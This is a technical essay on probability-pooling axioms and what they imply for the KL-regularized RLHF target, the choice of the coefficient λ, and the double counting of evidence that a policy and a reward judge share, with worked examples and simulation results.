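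This proof does not establish that the weights sum to one, which requires the further assumption of unanimity preservation. If the rule must also treat all sources alike, the weights are equal. Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* restates the theorem with minor corrections, as one of six theorems for different kinds of evidence, and also leaves the sum of the weights open. The KL-regularized target therefore meets all three of Russell and colleagues' conditions, but it fails unanimity preservation, and it fails external Bayesianity for evidence that only shifts the odds.

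### What the linear pool preserves

The linear pool satisfies a different axiom, eventwise independence, which requires the pooled probability of an event (any set of answers) to depend only on the sources' probabilities for that event. McConway showed in 1981 that this axiom is equivalent to marginalization, the property that dropping detail before pooling gives the same result as dropping it afterwards.

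If there are at least three possible answers, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy eventwise independence and preserve unanimity. Dietrich and List credit this theorem to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of "A or B" depends only on the probabilities the sources assign to "A or B". If A and B are mutually exclusive, it must also equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B, so the pooling function has to be additive. An additive function that stays between 0 and 1 is a weighted sum. The weights must also be the same for every event, so a linear pool cannot give a source more weight on the topics where it is most reliable.

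Marginalization matters for language because a model builds a reply one token at a time. Suppose two sources each give "Yes" and "No" a 50% chance as the opening word of a reply. They agree on how to continue after "Yes" and disagree on how to continue after "No". With equal weights, the pools are:

| Reply | Source 1 | Source 2 | Geometric, step by step | Geometric, whole replies | Linear, whole replies |
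|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Yes, certainly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| No, it isn't | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| No, never | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Pooling whole replies geometrically gives "Yes" a probability of 62.5%, although both sources give it 50%. A geometric pool takes probability away from replies to which the sources assign different probabilities, and here they differ only on how to phrase a "no". Pooling step by step avoids the shift because it sets the probability of the opening word before it pools the phrasings. Both methods give the same probabilities for what follows each opening word, as Conditionalization guarantees.

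The linear pool has the opposite strengths. It gives the right probability for the opening word at any level of detail. Once that word is known, averaging the next-word probabilities with fixed weights is generally wrong, because each source's weight should scale with the probability it gave that word. This problem doesn't show in the table because each opening word had the same probability under both sources.

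The KL-regularized target similarly depends on whole replies. Its probability for an opening word is proportional to the policy's probability for that word times the average of exp(r/λ) over the policy's continuations. Suppose the policy is equally likely to open with "Yes" or "No", every "Yes" reply scores 1, and "No" replies are equally likely to score 0 or 2. Both openings have an expected score of 1, but with λ = 1 the target opens with "No" 61% of the time. A system that adjusted each word by its expected score would open with "No" half the time.

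It isn't obvious that a pooling rule should satisfy marginalization. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) gives an example in which someone asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether he is an extraterrestrial. Both favor New Jersey, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.9, but the second is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The sensible response is to ignore the second political scientist on both questions. A rule with fixed weights that satisfies marginalization can't use the answer about extraterrestrials to discount the answer about where Nixon lives. A geometric pool with fixed weights wouldn't discount it either, but the example shows that opinions about other events can be relevant.

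### Order effects and their costs

Russell and colleagues show how a group that averages its members' probabilities can be certain to lose money. In their example, a company's board has two equal factions. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these probabilities. Both factions treat the two outcomes as independent. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both factions give this a probability of 5/9, so the board calculates an expected payout of $20,556 and accepts.

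The anvil factory then fails, so the first bet will pay only if balloons succeed. The broker offers a second bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if balloons fail. The board's average probability for that is 1/2, so it expects $18,500 and accepts again. It has now spent $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whatever happens. If anvils had succeeded, the broker would have offered the opposite second bet, with the same result. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. No single member could be trapped this way, because members who doubt balloons would decline the second bet if anvils succeeded, and the others would decline it if anvils failed. The board accepts in both cases because it takes a new average of its members' probabilities after the news. If it had updated its original average instead, it would have put the chance that balloons fail at 4/9 and declined.

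With equal weights, the geometric pool gives each of the four combinations of outcomes a probability of 1/4. The first bet then wins with probability 1/2 and has an expected payout of $18,500, so the board declines it, even though all its members agree that the probability of winning is 5/9. This is the same effect as the shift in "Yes" above. Russell and colleagues prove that, with two sources, any rule that satisfies Conditionalization and treats the sources alike will sometimes depart from a probability they share for an event. Geometric pooling still satisfies unanimity preservation only because that axiom applies to whole distributions.

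If the result depends on whether a group pools before or after an announcement, whoever controls the timing can also manipulate the result. Faria and Smith cite the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who described people trying to gain influence by insisting that the group record their opinions before the outcome of an experiment. They would gain nothing from this under an externally Bayesian rule. The group would also not need to meet again after new data arrive, because it could just update the old pool.

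The linear pool prevents another kind of manipulation, because an organizer cannot change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events under discussion. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, treat both axioms as protections against manipulation, so avoiding manipulation doesn't settle the choice by itself. For a policy and a judge, protection against order effects seems more useful when evidence arrives during use, for example when a system adds a retrieved document to what both read. Protection against regrouping matters more when many differently worded replies have the same meaning.

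A common objection to geometric pools is that any source can veto an answer by giving it probability zero, even wrongly. Baccelli and Stewart reply that the veto is correct when the zero comes from genuine evidence. Suppose two sources start from the running example's policy, then one receives evidence that rules out A and the other receives evidence that rules out C. Their combined evidence leaves only B. A geometric pool gives B probability 1, while an equally weighted linear pool gives it only 0.54. This defense requires that the sources never rule out the correct answer, which is a strong assumption for a trained model.

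Faria and Smith address an objection from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who found it perverse to fix the weights before seeing how well each source performs. A group should shift weight toward its better forecasters as evidence about them accumulates. Plain external Bayesianity doesn't allow this, because the evidence would change the weights as well as the opinions. Faria and Smith therefore weaken the axiom for problems with several related variables, so that the weights for one variable can depend on the values of others.

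In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana object to pooling into a single distribution and propose keeping a set of distributions instead. They argue that pooling into a set commutes with more kinds of updating than pooling into any single distribution does. A system that has to sample an answer would still need some way to choose from the set.

Probabilities alone don't show which evidence the sources share. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3. Together they have seen 110 tosses if they saw none in common, but only 100 if Beatrice's tosses were among Ahmed's.

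Full distributions over the coin's bias, unlike single numbers, would show how much evidence each person has, but not how much of it overlaps. If both started from a uniform distribution, an equally weighted geometric pool of their distributions would behave as if the group had seen 55 tosses, fewer than Ahmed saw on his own. If Beatrice's tosses were among Ahmed's, the right weights would be 1 for him and 0 for her. External Bayesianity allows both these weights and equal weights, because each pair sums to one, so it doesn't determine which pair to use.

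### Testing the KL-regularized target

Suppose the policy and the judge have the same evidence and interpret it the same way, so both give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With b = 1, the KL-regularized target is proportional to the squares of these numbers (0.36, 0.09 and 0.01), or about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. In general, the target is proportional to the shared distribution raised to the power 1 + b, which amounts to counting the shared evidence 1 + b times. With λ = 0.1, b is 10, so the evidence counts eleven times and A's probability is above 99.9%.

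No choice of λ fixes this, because the policy's weight is already 1 and the weights sum to 1 only if the judge's weight is zero. Setting a = 1 − b in the tempered objective of Wang and colleagues fixes it. When the sources agree, the target is then their shared distribution.

A large judge weight can sharpen the target even when the policy is indifferent. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) considers a choice between two outputs by a population with mixed preferences. The target multiplies the policy's odds by the population's odds raised to the power 1/λ, which is typically 10 or 100. If 60% of people prefer one of two synonyms and the policy is indifferent, a λ of 0.1 overstates this mild preference by counting it ten times, so the target chooses the more popular word 98% of the time.

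With λ = 1 and an indifferent policy, the target would match the 60% preference exactly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the λ = 1 case where the policy is not indifferent. If the policy also favors the first word by 60% to 40%, the odds multiply and the target chooses it 69% of the time. The paper calls the difference between the target and the judge's preference "algorithmic bias" and shows that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences doesn't remove it. Whether this difference is an error depends on where the policy's preference came from. If the policy learned it from the same sort of people as the judge, the target counts their taste twice. Multiplying the odds may be right if the policy has separate information about which word fits.

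The target can be less concentrated than the policy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures concentration by the probability that two independent draws give the same reply, and notes that the result depends on the reward, the starting policy and the distribution one wants to match. In the running example, where the judge favors answers that are unlikely under the policy, this probability falls from 0.46 under the policy to 0.34 under the target with λ = 1. When the judge agrees with the policy, it rises to 0.65. The paper also separates errors caused by limited data or imperfect training from errors caused by the objective. More data can remove the first kind, but overcounting comes from the objective and would remain even with perfect training.

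Sharpening is clearly a mistake when the shared distribution is calibrated and someone samples from the target or relies on its probabilities. If A is correct in 60% of such cases, a target that gives it 78% is overconfident. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions OpenAI's finding that training on human feedback harmed GPT-4's calibration in question answering. Overcounting could cause this, but so could imperfect training, and the finding doesn't distinguish between them.

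A system that outputs only its top answer is less vulnerable, since squaring a distribution leaves the order of the answers unchanged. It can still go wrong if the policy has evidence of its own. Suppose the shared evidence favors A over B by 2 to 1, and evidence available only to the policy favors B by 3 to 1. The combined evidence favors B by 3 to 2, so the policy alone would answer B. With b = 1, the target counts the shared evidence twice, because it multiplies the policy's odds by the judge's 2 to 1, and it favors A by 4 to 3.

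Sharpening can also be useful when a policy spreads its probability more widely than its evidence warrants. In Hou's experiment, the most common answer among 32 samples was right more than twice as often as a single sample. Concentrating that policy on its favored answers would have improved accuracy even without a judge. This is a reason to raise the policy's weight by an amount that depends on its calibration, which the KL coefficient doesn't measure.

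*Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) suggests weights that sum to one as a default when it is unknown how much evidence the sources share. Such weights assume that the sources are completely redundant, so they tend to give cautious probabilities when the sources are only weakly related. Giving every source a weight of one assumes independence and risks overconfidence. For a policy and a judge, the default also requires the judge's scores r to be scaled so that exp(r) represents the judge's actual probabilities. If the scores are twice as large as they should be, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 count the shared evidence one and a half times.

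## Pooling axioms when the judge knows something the policy does not

When the weights sum to one, pooling two matching reports gives the same result as a single report, which is too cautious if the reports rest on separate evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all assign an event a probability of 0.9. If each expert started from a much lower probability and has private evidence for the event, their combined evidence supports a probability above 0.9.

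The correct combined probability depends on the probabilities the experts started with. Suppose two experts both report 0.9. If both began at 0.5, each has seen evidence that multiplies the odds by 9. Together the two pieces multiply the odds by 81, which gives a probability of 0.988. If both began at 0.1, each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 81, and the combined probability is 0.999. If both began at 0.95, each has seen evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 0.81. A pooling rule that preserves unanimity returns 0.9 in every case, which is correct only if both experts began at 0.9 and have learned nothing since.

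External Bayesianity is no longer compelling here, for a similar reason. It requires the pool to update by L when both sources update by the same likelihood function L, as if they had seen one piece of evidence. If each source instead saw a separate, independent laboratory test, and the two tests happened to have the same strength, the pool should update by L².

### The axiom for private evidence

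Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with individualwise Bayesianity. With F for the pooling rule and U for an update on a likelihood function L, as before, the axiom is

F(U(p), q) = U(F(p, q)) and F(p, U(q)) = U(F(p, q))

for all p and q and every positive L. It makes no difference whether one source learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. A rule that violates the axiom would reward anyone who could control when a source acquires its information.

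Dietrich and List prove that the multiplicative pools are the only rules that satisfy this axiom. The proof is short. Let u be the uniform distribution, and let p₀ stand for F(u, u), whatever that happens to be. Multiplying a uniform distribution by p and rescaling gives p, so p is what u becomes after an update on a likelihood function equal to p. By the axiom, the same update can be applied after pooling:

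F(p, u) = F(u, u) updated on p, which is proportional to p₀ · p

The same step for the other source gives

F(p, q) = F(p, u) updated on q, which is proportional to p₀ · p · q

This is the multiplicative pool with p₀ as its calibrating distribution. Conversely, replacing p with p·L multiplies the product by L, so every multiplicative pool satisfies the axiom.

This theorem needs no continuity assumption and no condition on single answers, unlike the theorems for the geometric pool. Private updates can turn a pair of uniform distributions into any other pair, so the value of F at the uniform pair determines F everywhere. Common updates can't do this, which is why external Bayesianity allows weights that vary with the opinions.

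### Dividing out a shared prior

The theorem leaves p₀ open. To fix it, Dietrich and List consider sources that share a prior distribution s and have no private evidence. Both then report s, and the pool should also be s. Since the pool is proportional to p₀·s·s, p₀ must be proportional to 1/s. The rule for two sources becomes

p(y) · q(y) / s(y), rescaled to sum to one.

Each report includes the prior s, so the product of two reports counts it twice, and dividing by s removes the extra copy. With n sources, the product counts the prior n times, so the rule divides by s^(n−1).

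Leaving out this correction can reverse the effect of the evidence. Suppose it rains on 10% of days, and two forecasters who have seen separate signs of rain both put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30%. Multiplying their reports without the correction gives 16%, lower than either report. Dividing out the shared 10% gives 62%.

A uniform p₀ is right if the shared prior is uniform. Dietrich and List derive it from an axiom called indifference preservation, which says that if every source reports a uniform distribution, the pooled distribution is also uniform. They consider this axiom plausible only when the sources have no shared background information. If the sources began from different priors, they suggest pooling those priors geometrically into a group prior. The result has no free parameters, but it requires knowing every source's prior.

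In *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, Razo and Cohen (2026) compare the two kinds of pool by giving both inputs the same exponent and working out its value in each case. If the inputs are opinions about the same question, combining two identical opinions should return the same opinion, so the exponent must be 1/2. If they are separate factors, a uniform second factor should leave the first unchanged, so the exponent must be 1.

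The choice of exponent doesn't affect which single outcome ranks first, but Razo and Cohen show that it can matter when a system adds up probabilities before choosing. In their example, four outcomes have products proportional to 0.9, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose the outcomes are replies, and the first two give one answer while the last two give another. The first answer wins by 0.91 to 0.60 with exponent 1, but the second wins by 1.10 to 1.05 with exponent 1/2. A majority vote over sampled replies adds up probabilities this way, so its result depends on the common scale of the weights as well as their ratio.

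### What each kind of evidence requires of the weights

Dietrich classifies evidence by who learns it and by whether the group can represent it. Evidence is public if every source learns it and private if only one does. It is representable if it corresponds to an event the sources assign probabilities to, so that learning it rules out some possibilities. For example, a group that assigns probabilities only to weather cannot represent the news that the radio forecasts rain. The group can use that news only to shift the odds between kinds of weather, through a likelihood function.

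Six theorems state which rules give the same result whether updating comes before or after pooling. Wherever a rule exists, it is a weighted product of the sources' distributions, with these conditions on the weights:

| Who learns the evidence | Evidence only rules answers out | Evidence may also shift the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every source | None negative, at least one positive | None negative, sum to one |
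| Exactly one source | All positive | All equal to one |
| Any group of sources | All positive | No rule exists |

The theorems assume that at least one answer has positive probability under every source. The theorems that identify a rule also assume indifference preservation, and all of them except the theorem for weights equal to one assume continuity.

When evidence only rules answers out, the sum of the weights doesn't matter, but giving a source zero weight can matter. Raising a source's probabilities to the power zero turns them all into 1, so that source no longer rules anything out. This matters only if no other source has the same evidence, so public evidence requires just one positive weight.

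The public and private axioms conflict when evidence shifts the odds. If two sources both update on L, the public axiom multiplies the pool by L, while applying the private axiom twice multiplies it by L². A fixed rule that uses only the two distributions can't satisfy both axioms, because the distributions don't show whether the sources saw one piece of evidence or two.

Dietrich explores, without necessarily endorsing, a radical Bayesian view on which evidence is almost never public. Two people who watch the same car arrive see it from different angles, so strictly speaking they learn different things. But private evidence can still be correlated. Dietrich and List caution that its combined strength is then not the product of the separate likelihoods, and that individualwise Bayesianity no longer applies. The second view of the car, for example, adds little to the first. Multiplicative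 pooling requires the sources' evidence to be independent given the correct answer.

### When a geometric pool matches one Bayesian observer

In another approach, called supra-Bayesianism, a hypothetical observer treats the sources' reports as data and updates on them by Bayes' rule. The observer needs a probability for every combination of reports under every possible answer, and Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find or agree on such a model.

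Baccelli and Stewart describe a case where a geometric pool gives the observer's answer without that model. The sources start from a common prior that rules nothing out. Each then learns, correctly, that some possibilities are false, and reports its full distribution. Everyone knows what each source could have learned. Under these assumptions, a geometric pool with positive weights that sum to one equals the common prior updated on everything the sources have learned. Linear pooling achieves this only if all the sources learned the same thing.

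This is because each report is the common prior, rescaled, on the possibilities its source has not excluded, and zero elsewhere. On the possibilities that no source has excluded, the weighted product is therefore proportional to the prior raised to the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to one, the product is proportional to the prior itself, so the individual weights have no effect, and a source with weight 0.01 contributes as much as one with weight 0.99.

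A geometric pool can be more confident than any of its sources. In an example from Baccelli and Stewart, there are four equally likely possibilities. One source rules out the fourth, and the other rules out the second and third. The event "first or third" has probability 2/3 under the first source and 1/2 under the second, but the pool gives it probability 1, because the first possibility is the only one neither source rules out.

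Whether a geometric pool is too cautious, as it was for the experts at 0.9, depends on what the sources report. Suppose two instruments are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the prior probability of the event is 0.5. Each expert reads one instrument, and both readings are positive. If the experts report only the probability of the event, the geometric pool of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9. If each instead reports a joint distribution over the event and both readings, each has ruled out a negative reading on one instrument, so the pool keeps only the cases where both are positive. These have prior probability 0.5·0.9·0.9 = 0.405 with the event and 0.5·0.1·0.1 = 0.005 without it, so the pooled probability of the event is 0.988, which is correct.

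Dietrich interprets the missing rule in the table in the same way. If the set of possibilities were detailed enough to describe all the evidence, every piece of evidence would rule out some of them, and the conflict between public and private evidence would disappear. A language model gives probabilities to replies, but not to combinations of a correct reply and the evidence a judge might see, so pooling it with a judge has to use likelihoods.

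### Reading the KL-regularized target as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target p(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) as a posterior distribution, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. On this view, choosing the target and approximating it are separate tasks, and training is only one way to approximate it.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom in a method for models that developers cannot retrain. It treats a model available only through a commercial interface as the prior. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel, estimates how much reward each run will earn, and at intervals drops weak runs and duplicates strong ones. With enough runs, the result approaches a sample from the target, although the model never changes. In tests on shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting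 alone, and with enough computation it also beat a standard form of reinforcement learning.

The Bayesian reading comes from an older framework called control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, defines a yes/no variable for whether an action is "optimal" and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward, exp(r). Updating on "yes" then multiplies the prior probability of each action by exp(r). Levine grants that this choice of probability may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary".

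The reward r can't be positive if exp(r) is to be a probability, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. When scores have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from every score ensures this. In the running example, subtracting 2 gives scores of −2, −1 and 0, and "optimality" probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying these by the policy's probabilities and rescaling gives (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), the same target as before with λ = 1.

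The formula still doesn't make the score evidence in the ordinary sense. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects that the framework does not validly infer which actions are optimal, and that its posteriors can be arbitrarily poor. In the running example, if the scores are exactly right, C is certainly the best answer, and the probability that A is best is 0 rather than 0.14. If the scores are uncertain, the probability that A is best depends on how uncertain they are, which exp(r) does not reflect.

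Levine describes another problem that arises when chance affects the outcome. Suppose one action always earns 0, while another earns 10 with probability 0.01 and −1 otherwise. The second action has an expected reward of −0.89. But the average of exp(r) is 1 for the first action and about 221 for the second, so with equal priors and λ = 1 the posterior puts more than 99% of its probability on the second action. This happens because updating on success amounts to assuming good luck. Levine corrects it with an approximation that keeps the probabilities of chance events fixed during the update. The problem can arise for an agent that acts in an unpredictable environment, but not for a single reply with a fixed score.

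### How often the target counts each source's evidence

Even under the Bayesian reading, the effect of new evidence depends on whether the policy or the judge receives it. If only the policy learns something with likelihood L, p becomes p·L and the target changes by a factor of L. If only the judge learns it, and the score is a log-likelihood, r becomes r + log L. The target then changes by a factor of L^b, where b = 1/λ, so the evidence counts b times instead of once.

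In the running example, suppose one of the two sources learns something that is four times as likely if C is correct as if A or B is. The target's probability for C changes as follows:

| λ | b | Before | Only the policy learns it | Only the judge learns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The policy's column also gives the result of updating the pool itself on the evidence, so it is the correct result in each row. The judge's column matches it only when b = 1. Individualwise Bayesianity therefore requires both weights to be 1 if r is a true log-likelihood.

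The condition on units is essential. Suppose a judge scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0, and its verdict multiplies the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one by nine. The gap between them in log-likelihood units is log(9) = 2.20, not 1, so the correct target has b = 2.20 on the judge's own scale, or λ = 0.46. A judge weight other than 1 can therefore be a conversion between units, and λ reflects how much evidence a one-point gap in the score represents.

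A λ of 0.1 would be right if a one-point gap in r were worth ten units of log-likelihood, enough to multiply the odds by about 22,000. It would also be right if r were the log-likelihood from one rater's evidence and stood for ten raters whose evidence was independent and equally strong. Developers don't usually choose λ this way. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers "limited guidance" on such settings. Hwang and colleagues set the coefficient to 1 when training their reward estimator and adjust the sampling temperature afterwards.

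### Updating on a loss instead of a likelihood

Statisticians have a theory of updating without a likelihood, and it might seem to license other values of b. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, start with someone who wants to learn a quantity θ, such as a median, without modeling the process that produces the data. A loss function l(θ, x) measures how badly a value θ fits an observation x. For the median, the loss is the distance between θ and x. The update they recommend is

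new belief in θ ∝ prior belief in θ · exp(−l(θ, x))

The result is a Gibbs posterior, which has the same form as the KL-regularized target when θ is an answer and the loss is −r/λ.

The central assumption is coherence. Updating on one observation and then on another must give the same result as a single update on the sum of their losses. Bissiri and colleagues also assume that:

- ruling out values of θ before an update has the same effect as ruling them out afterwards;
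- a higher loss on some values, with the rest unchanged, lowers their total probability;
- a loss that is the same for every θ leaves the prior as it was;
- adding a constant to the loss changes nothing.

These assumptions lead to the exponential form. In a second derivation, the new belief minimizes the expected loss plus a divergence from the prior, and coherence requires that divergence to be KL. These results support both the exponential form and the KL penalty, although *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) calls the underlying definition of coherence restrictive.

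The assumptions do not determine b, however. Multiplying every loss by the same positive number w gives another update that satisfies all of them. In the median example, w depends on the unit of length. A data point one kilometer from a candidate value divides that value's weight by 2.72 if the loss is in kilometers, and by 2.72 to the power 1,000 if it is in meters. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore stresses that the loss must be calibrated against the prior for the result to be meaningful as a probability distribution.

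*Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) gives one way to calibrate the scale, choosing it so that ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability do so at that rate. The analogous method for a policy and a judge would choose b so that the target's probabilities match how often answers are correct. This requires questions with known answers, so the scale comes from those data rather than from the coherence argument.

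Coherence constrains how the judge's weight should grow with more evidence. If ten raters score an answer independently, their losses add, so the update should use the sum of their scores. A developer who averages the ten scores and leaves b unchanged gives all ten raters together the weight of one. But running a deterministic reward model ten times produces no new evidence, so adding its identical scores would count the same evidence ten times. Bissiri and colleagues assume that the data are independent of the information behind the prior, so their framework doesn't cover a judge that only repeats information already in the policy.

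The prior also has to be a belief about which θ is best. A language model's probability for a reply is the chance that the model generates it, which may be a poor estimate of the chance that it is the best reply. PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a method's expected loss on new data, gives a separate justification for Gibbs posteriors, but its guarantees are about estimating a parameter. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which applies the same formula to explanations of a model's decisions, does not claim that the guarantees extend to its distribution over outputs. A distribution over replies would also need its own argument.

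### What evidence real judges add

Training on human preferences and training on verified correctness have the same objective and target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that they differ only in the source of r. That source determines whether the judge has evidence of its own, so a value of λ that is reasonable with one judge can be excessive with another.

A proof checker is the clearest case of separate evidence. The policy may give a proof high probability because it resembles proofs in its training data, while the checker tests every step. A failed check rules the proof out, so its target probability should be zero. If an invalid proof scores minus infinity, any positive judge weight b gives the same target, as in the part of Dietrich's table for evidence that rules answers out. With scores of 0 and 1, b must grow without limit to give that result,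 so a very large judge weight is correct.

A test suite for programs can justify the same treatment even when it misses errors. Suppose 20% of a policy's programs are correct, every correct program passes the tests, and 5% of the incorrect ones also pass. Discarding the failures leaves 20 correct programs for every 4 incorrect ones, so 83% of the remaining programs are correct. The tests don't distinguish between passing programs, so the choice among them still depends on the policy's probabilities. If correct programs sometimes fail because a test is wrong or unreliable, discarding every failure is too harsh and b should be finite.

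A reward model built from the same base model as the policy is a harder case, because its scores may contain the base model's preferences as well as new evidence from human comparisons. Suppose the judge starts from the running example's policy and then learns something four times as likely under C as under A or B. The judge's own distribution becomes (0.46, 0.23, 0.31). If its scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, the target with b = 1 is (0.73, 0.18, 0.08). The probability of C falls from 0.10 to 0.08, although the only new evidence favors C, because the target counts the shared prior twice. Scores of 0, 0 and log(4), which contain only the new evidence, give the correct result of (0.46, 0.23, 0.31).

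Changing the judge weight b cannot correct this, because it rescales the prior and the new evidence together. Subtracting the logarithm of the shared prior from the scores corrects it, as does lowering the policy weight. In this example the policy has no evidence that the judge lacks, so a policy weight of 0 and a judge weight of 1 would also work.

A model that judges its own replies may add no evidence, which would fit Zhou's finding that training a model on its own verdicts raised its approval rate but not its accuracy. A judge can also be independent and still useless. The format checker in Hou's experiment measured a definite property of each reply, but that property had almost no bearing on whether the answer was correct.

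Some judges combine evidence they share with the policy and evidence the policy lacks. If a model writes both a program and its tests, running the tests provides evidence the model did not have when it wrote the program. But if the model misread the task and sorted a list in the wrong direction, its tests may expect the wrong order too. Passing them is then good evidence that the program does what the model intended, but no evidence that the model understood the request.

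## What the weights should be when reliability is known

Suppose a policy and a judge are both calibrated on yes/no questions with even prior odds, and their evidence is independent given the correct answer. Both log-odds weights should then be 1, even if the policy is right 95% of the time and the judge only 55%. The weaker source already has less influence, because a calibrated source with little evidence gives probabilities near one half.

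For example, the policy might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 while the judge gives it 0.45. Their log-odds are 2.94 and −0.20, which sum to 2.74, or a probability of 0.94. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since the policy's evidence multiplies the odds by 19 and the judge's multiplies them by 9/11. Lowering the judge's weight to 0.1 would discount the judge twice, because its probability is already close to 0.5 to reflect how weak its evidence is.

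The intuition that unreliable sources deserve small weights fits linear pooling better than geometric or multiplicative pooling. Romeijn (2020) rewrites the linear pool as a Bayesian update on another person's opinion in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*. Under certain assumptions, the weight equals that person's "truth-conduciveness", the chance of endorsing a claim if it is true minus the chance of endorsing it if it is false. Someone who endorses 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones would have a weight of 0.5, and someone who endorses both equally often would have a weight of zero. In those other pools, the weight instead changes the strength of the evidence a report provides, which is already correct if the report is calibrated.

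Log-odds weights can therefore also correct a source's overconfidence or underconfidence and reduce double counting when sources share evidence.

### Distorted confidence and shared evidence

Tammet and colleagues tested these corrections in simulated worlds. Each world is a complete probability model of an outcome and two reports, so the correct combined probability can be calculated. In the basic world, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Each source receives a separate signal with a known reliability between 55% and 95%, and reports the probability that its signal justifies.

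The experiment gave both sources the same log-odds weight and varied it from 0.5 to 2.5. Loss was the average shortfall in log score, in bits, compared with the correct probability. A loss of 0.01 bits per question would leave a gambler, after 100 even-odds bets, with half the wealth of one who knew the correct probabilities.

| Evidence behind the two reports | Best common weight | Remaining loss (bits per question) |
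|---|---|---|
| Independent, with calibrated reports | 1 | 0 |
| The same observation for both | 1/2 | 0 |
| Independent, with reports at half their justified log-odds | 2 | 0 |
| One shared observation, plus one private observation each | 0.6 | 0.044 |

The weight of 2 for underconfident reports follows a general rule. A source that multiplies its justified log-odds by k should get a weight of 1/k. If the evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1 and the source reports 16 to 1, then k is 2 and the weight is 1/2. Sources with different distortions need different weights. In a world where one source doubled its log-odds and the other halved them, weights of 1/2 and 2 recovered the correct probability exactly, while the best single weight for both sources lost 0.1 bits per question.

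Two sources with independent evidence need weights of 1/2 each if they report twice the log-odds their evidence supports. Two calibrated sources with identical evidence also need weights of 1/2 each. So good performance from an equally weighted geometric pool doesn't by itself show whether the sources are overconfident or redundant.

No common weight is right for every question when the sources share only part of their evidence. In the half-shared world, the shared observation is right 80% of the time and each private one 75%. Suppose the shared observation favors "no" and both private ones favor "yes". Each source gives "yes" a probability of 0.43, because the shared observation is stronger than the one private observation that source has. All three observations together give "yes" a probability of 0.69, because the two private ones outweigh the shared one. With any positive common weight,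 the pooled probability of "yes" stays below 0.5. This pattern occurs on only 16% of questions but causes most of the remaining loss. The right common weight is 0.72 when all three observations agree and 0.5 when the private ones conflict.

The exact correction is to subtract the shared evidence once. If the reports have log-odds ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and the shared evidence contributes s to each, the combined log-odds are ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − s. In the pattern above, this is −0.29 − 0.29 + 1.39 = 0.81, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.69. Dividing out a shared prior is the same operation. Tammet and colleagues found that omitting this step lost 0.056 bits per question when the prior probability was 0.3.

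However, s varies from question to question, and we can't determine it from the reports. A comment on the forum post *Aggregating forecasts* suggests an approximation for human forecasters, which is to treat the historical base rate as their shared evidence and each forecaster's departure from it as private evidence.

### The cost of the wrong pool

Tammet and colleagues also measured the loss from using each standard pool, with equal weights, in worlds that suit a different pool. One of these worlds contains ambiguous questions. A question about "Cambridge" may concern the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, and each report gives the right probability for one reading. If the two readings are equally likely, the linear pool is exactly right.

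| World | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about alternative readings | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Calibrated reports, independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Doubled log-odds, independent evidence | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

All losses are in bits per question. The geometric pool has the smallest worst-case loss across these three worlds, which is some reason to use it when nothing is known about the sources. The exact figures depend on how the simulation drew its reports. A gambler who used the linear pool on independent evidence for 100 bets would end with 1/478 of the wealth of one who knew the correct probabilities.

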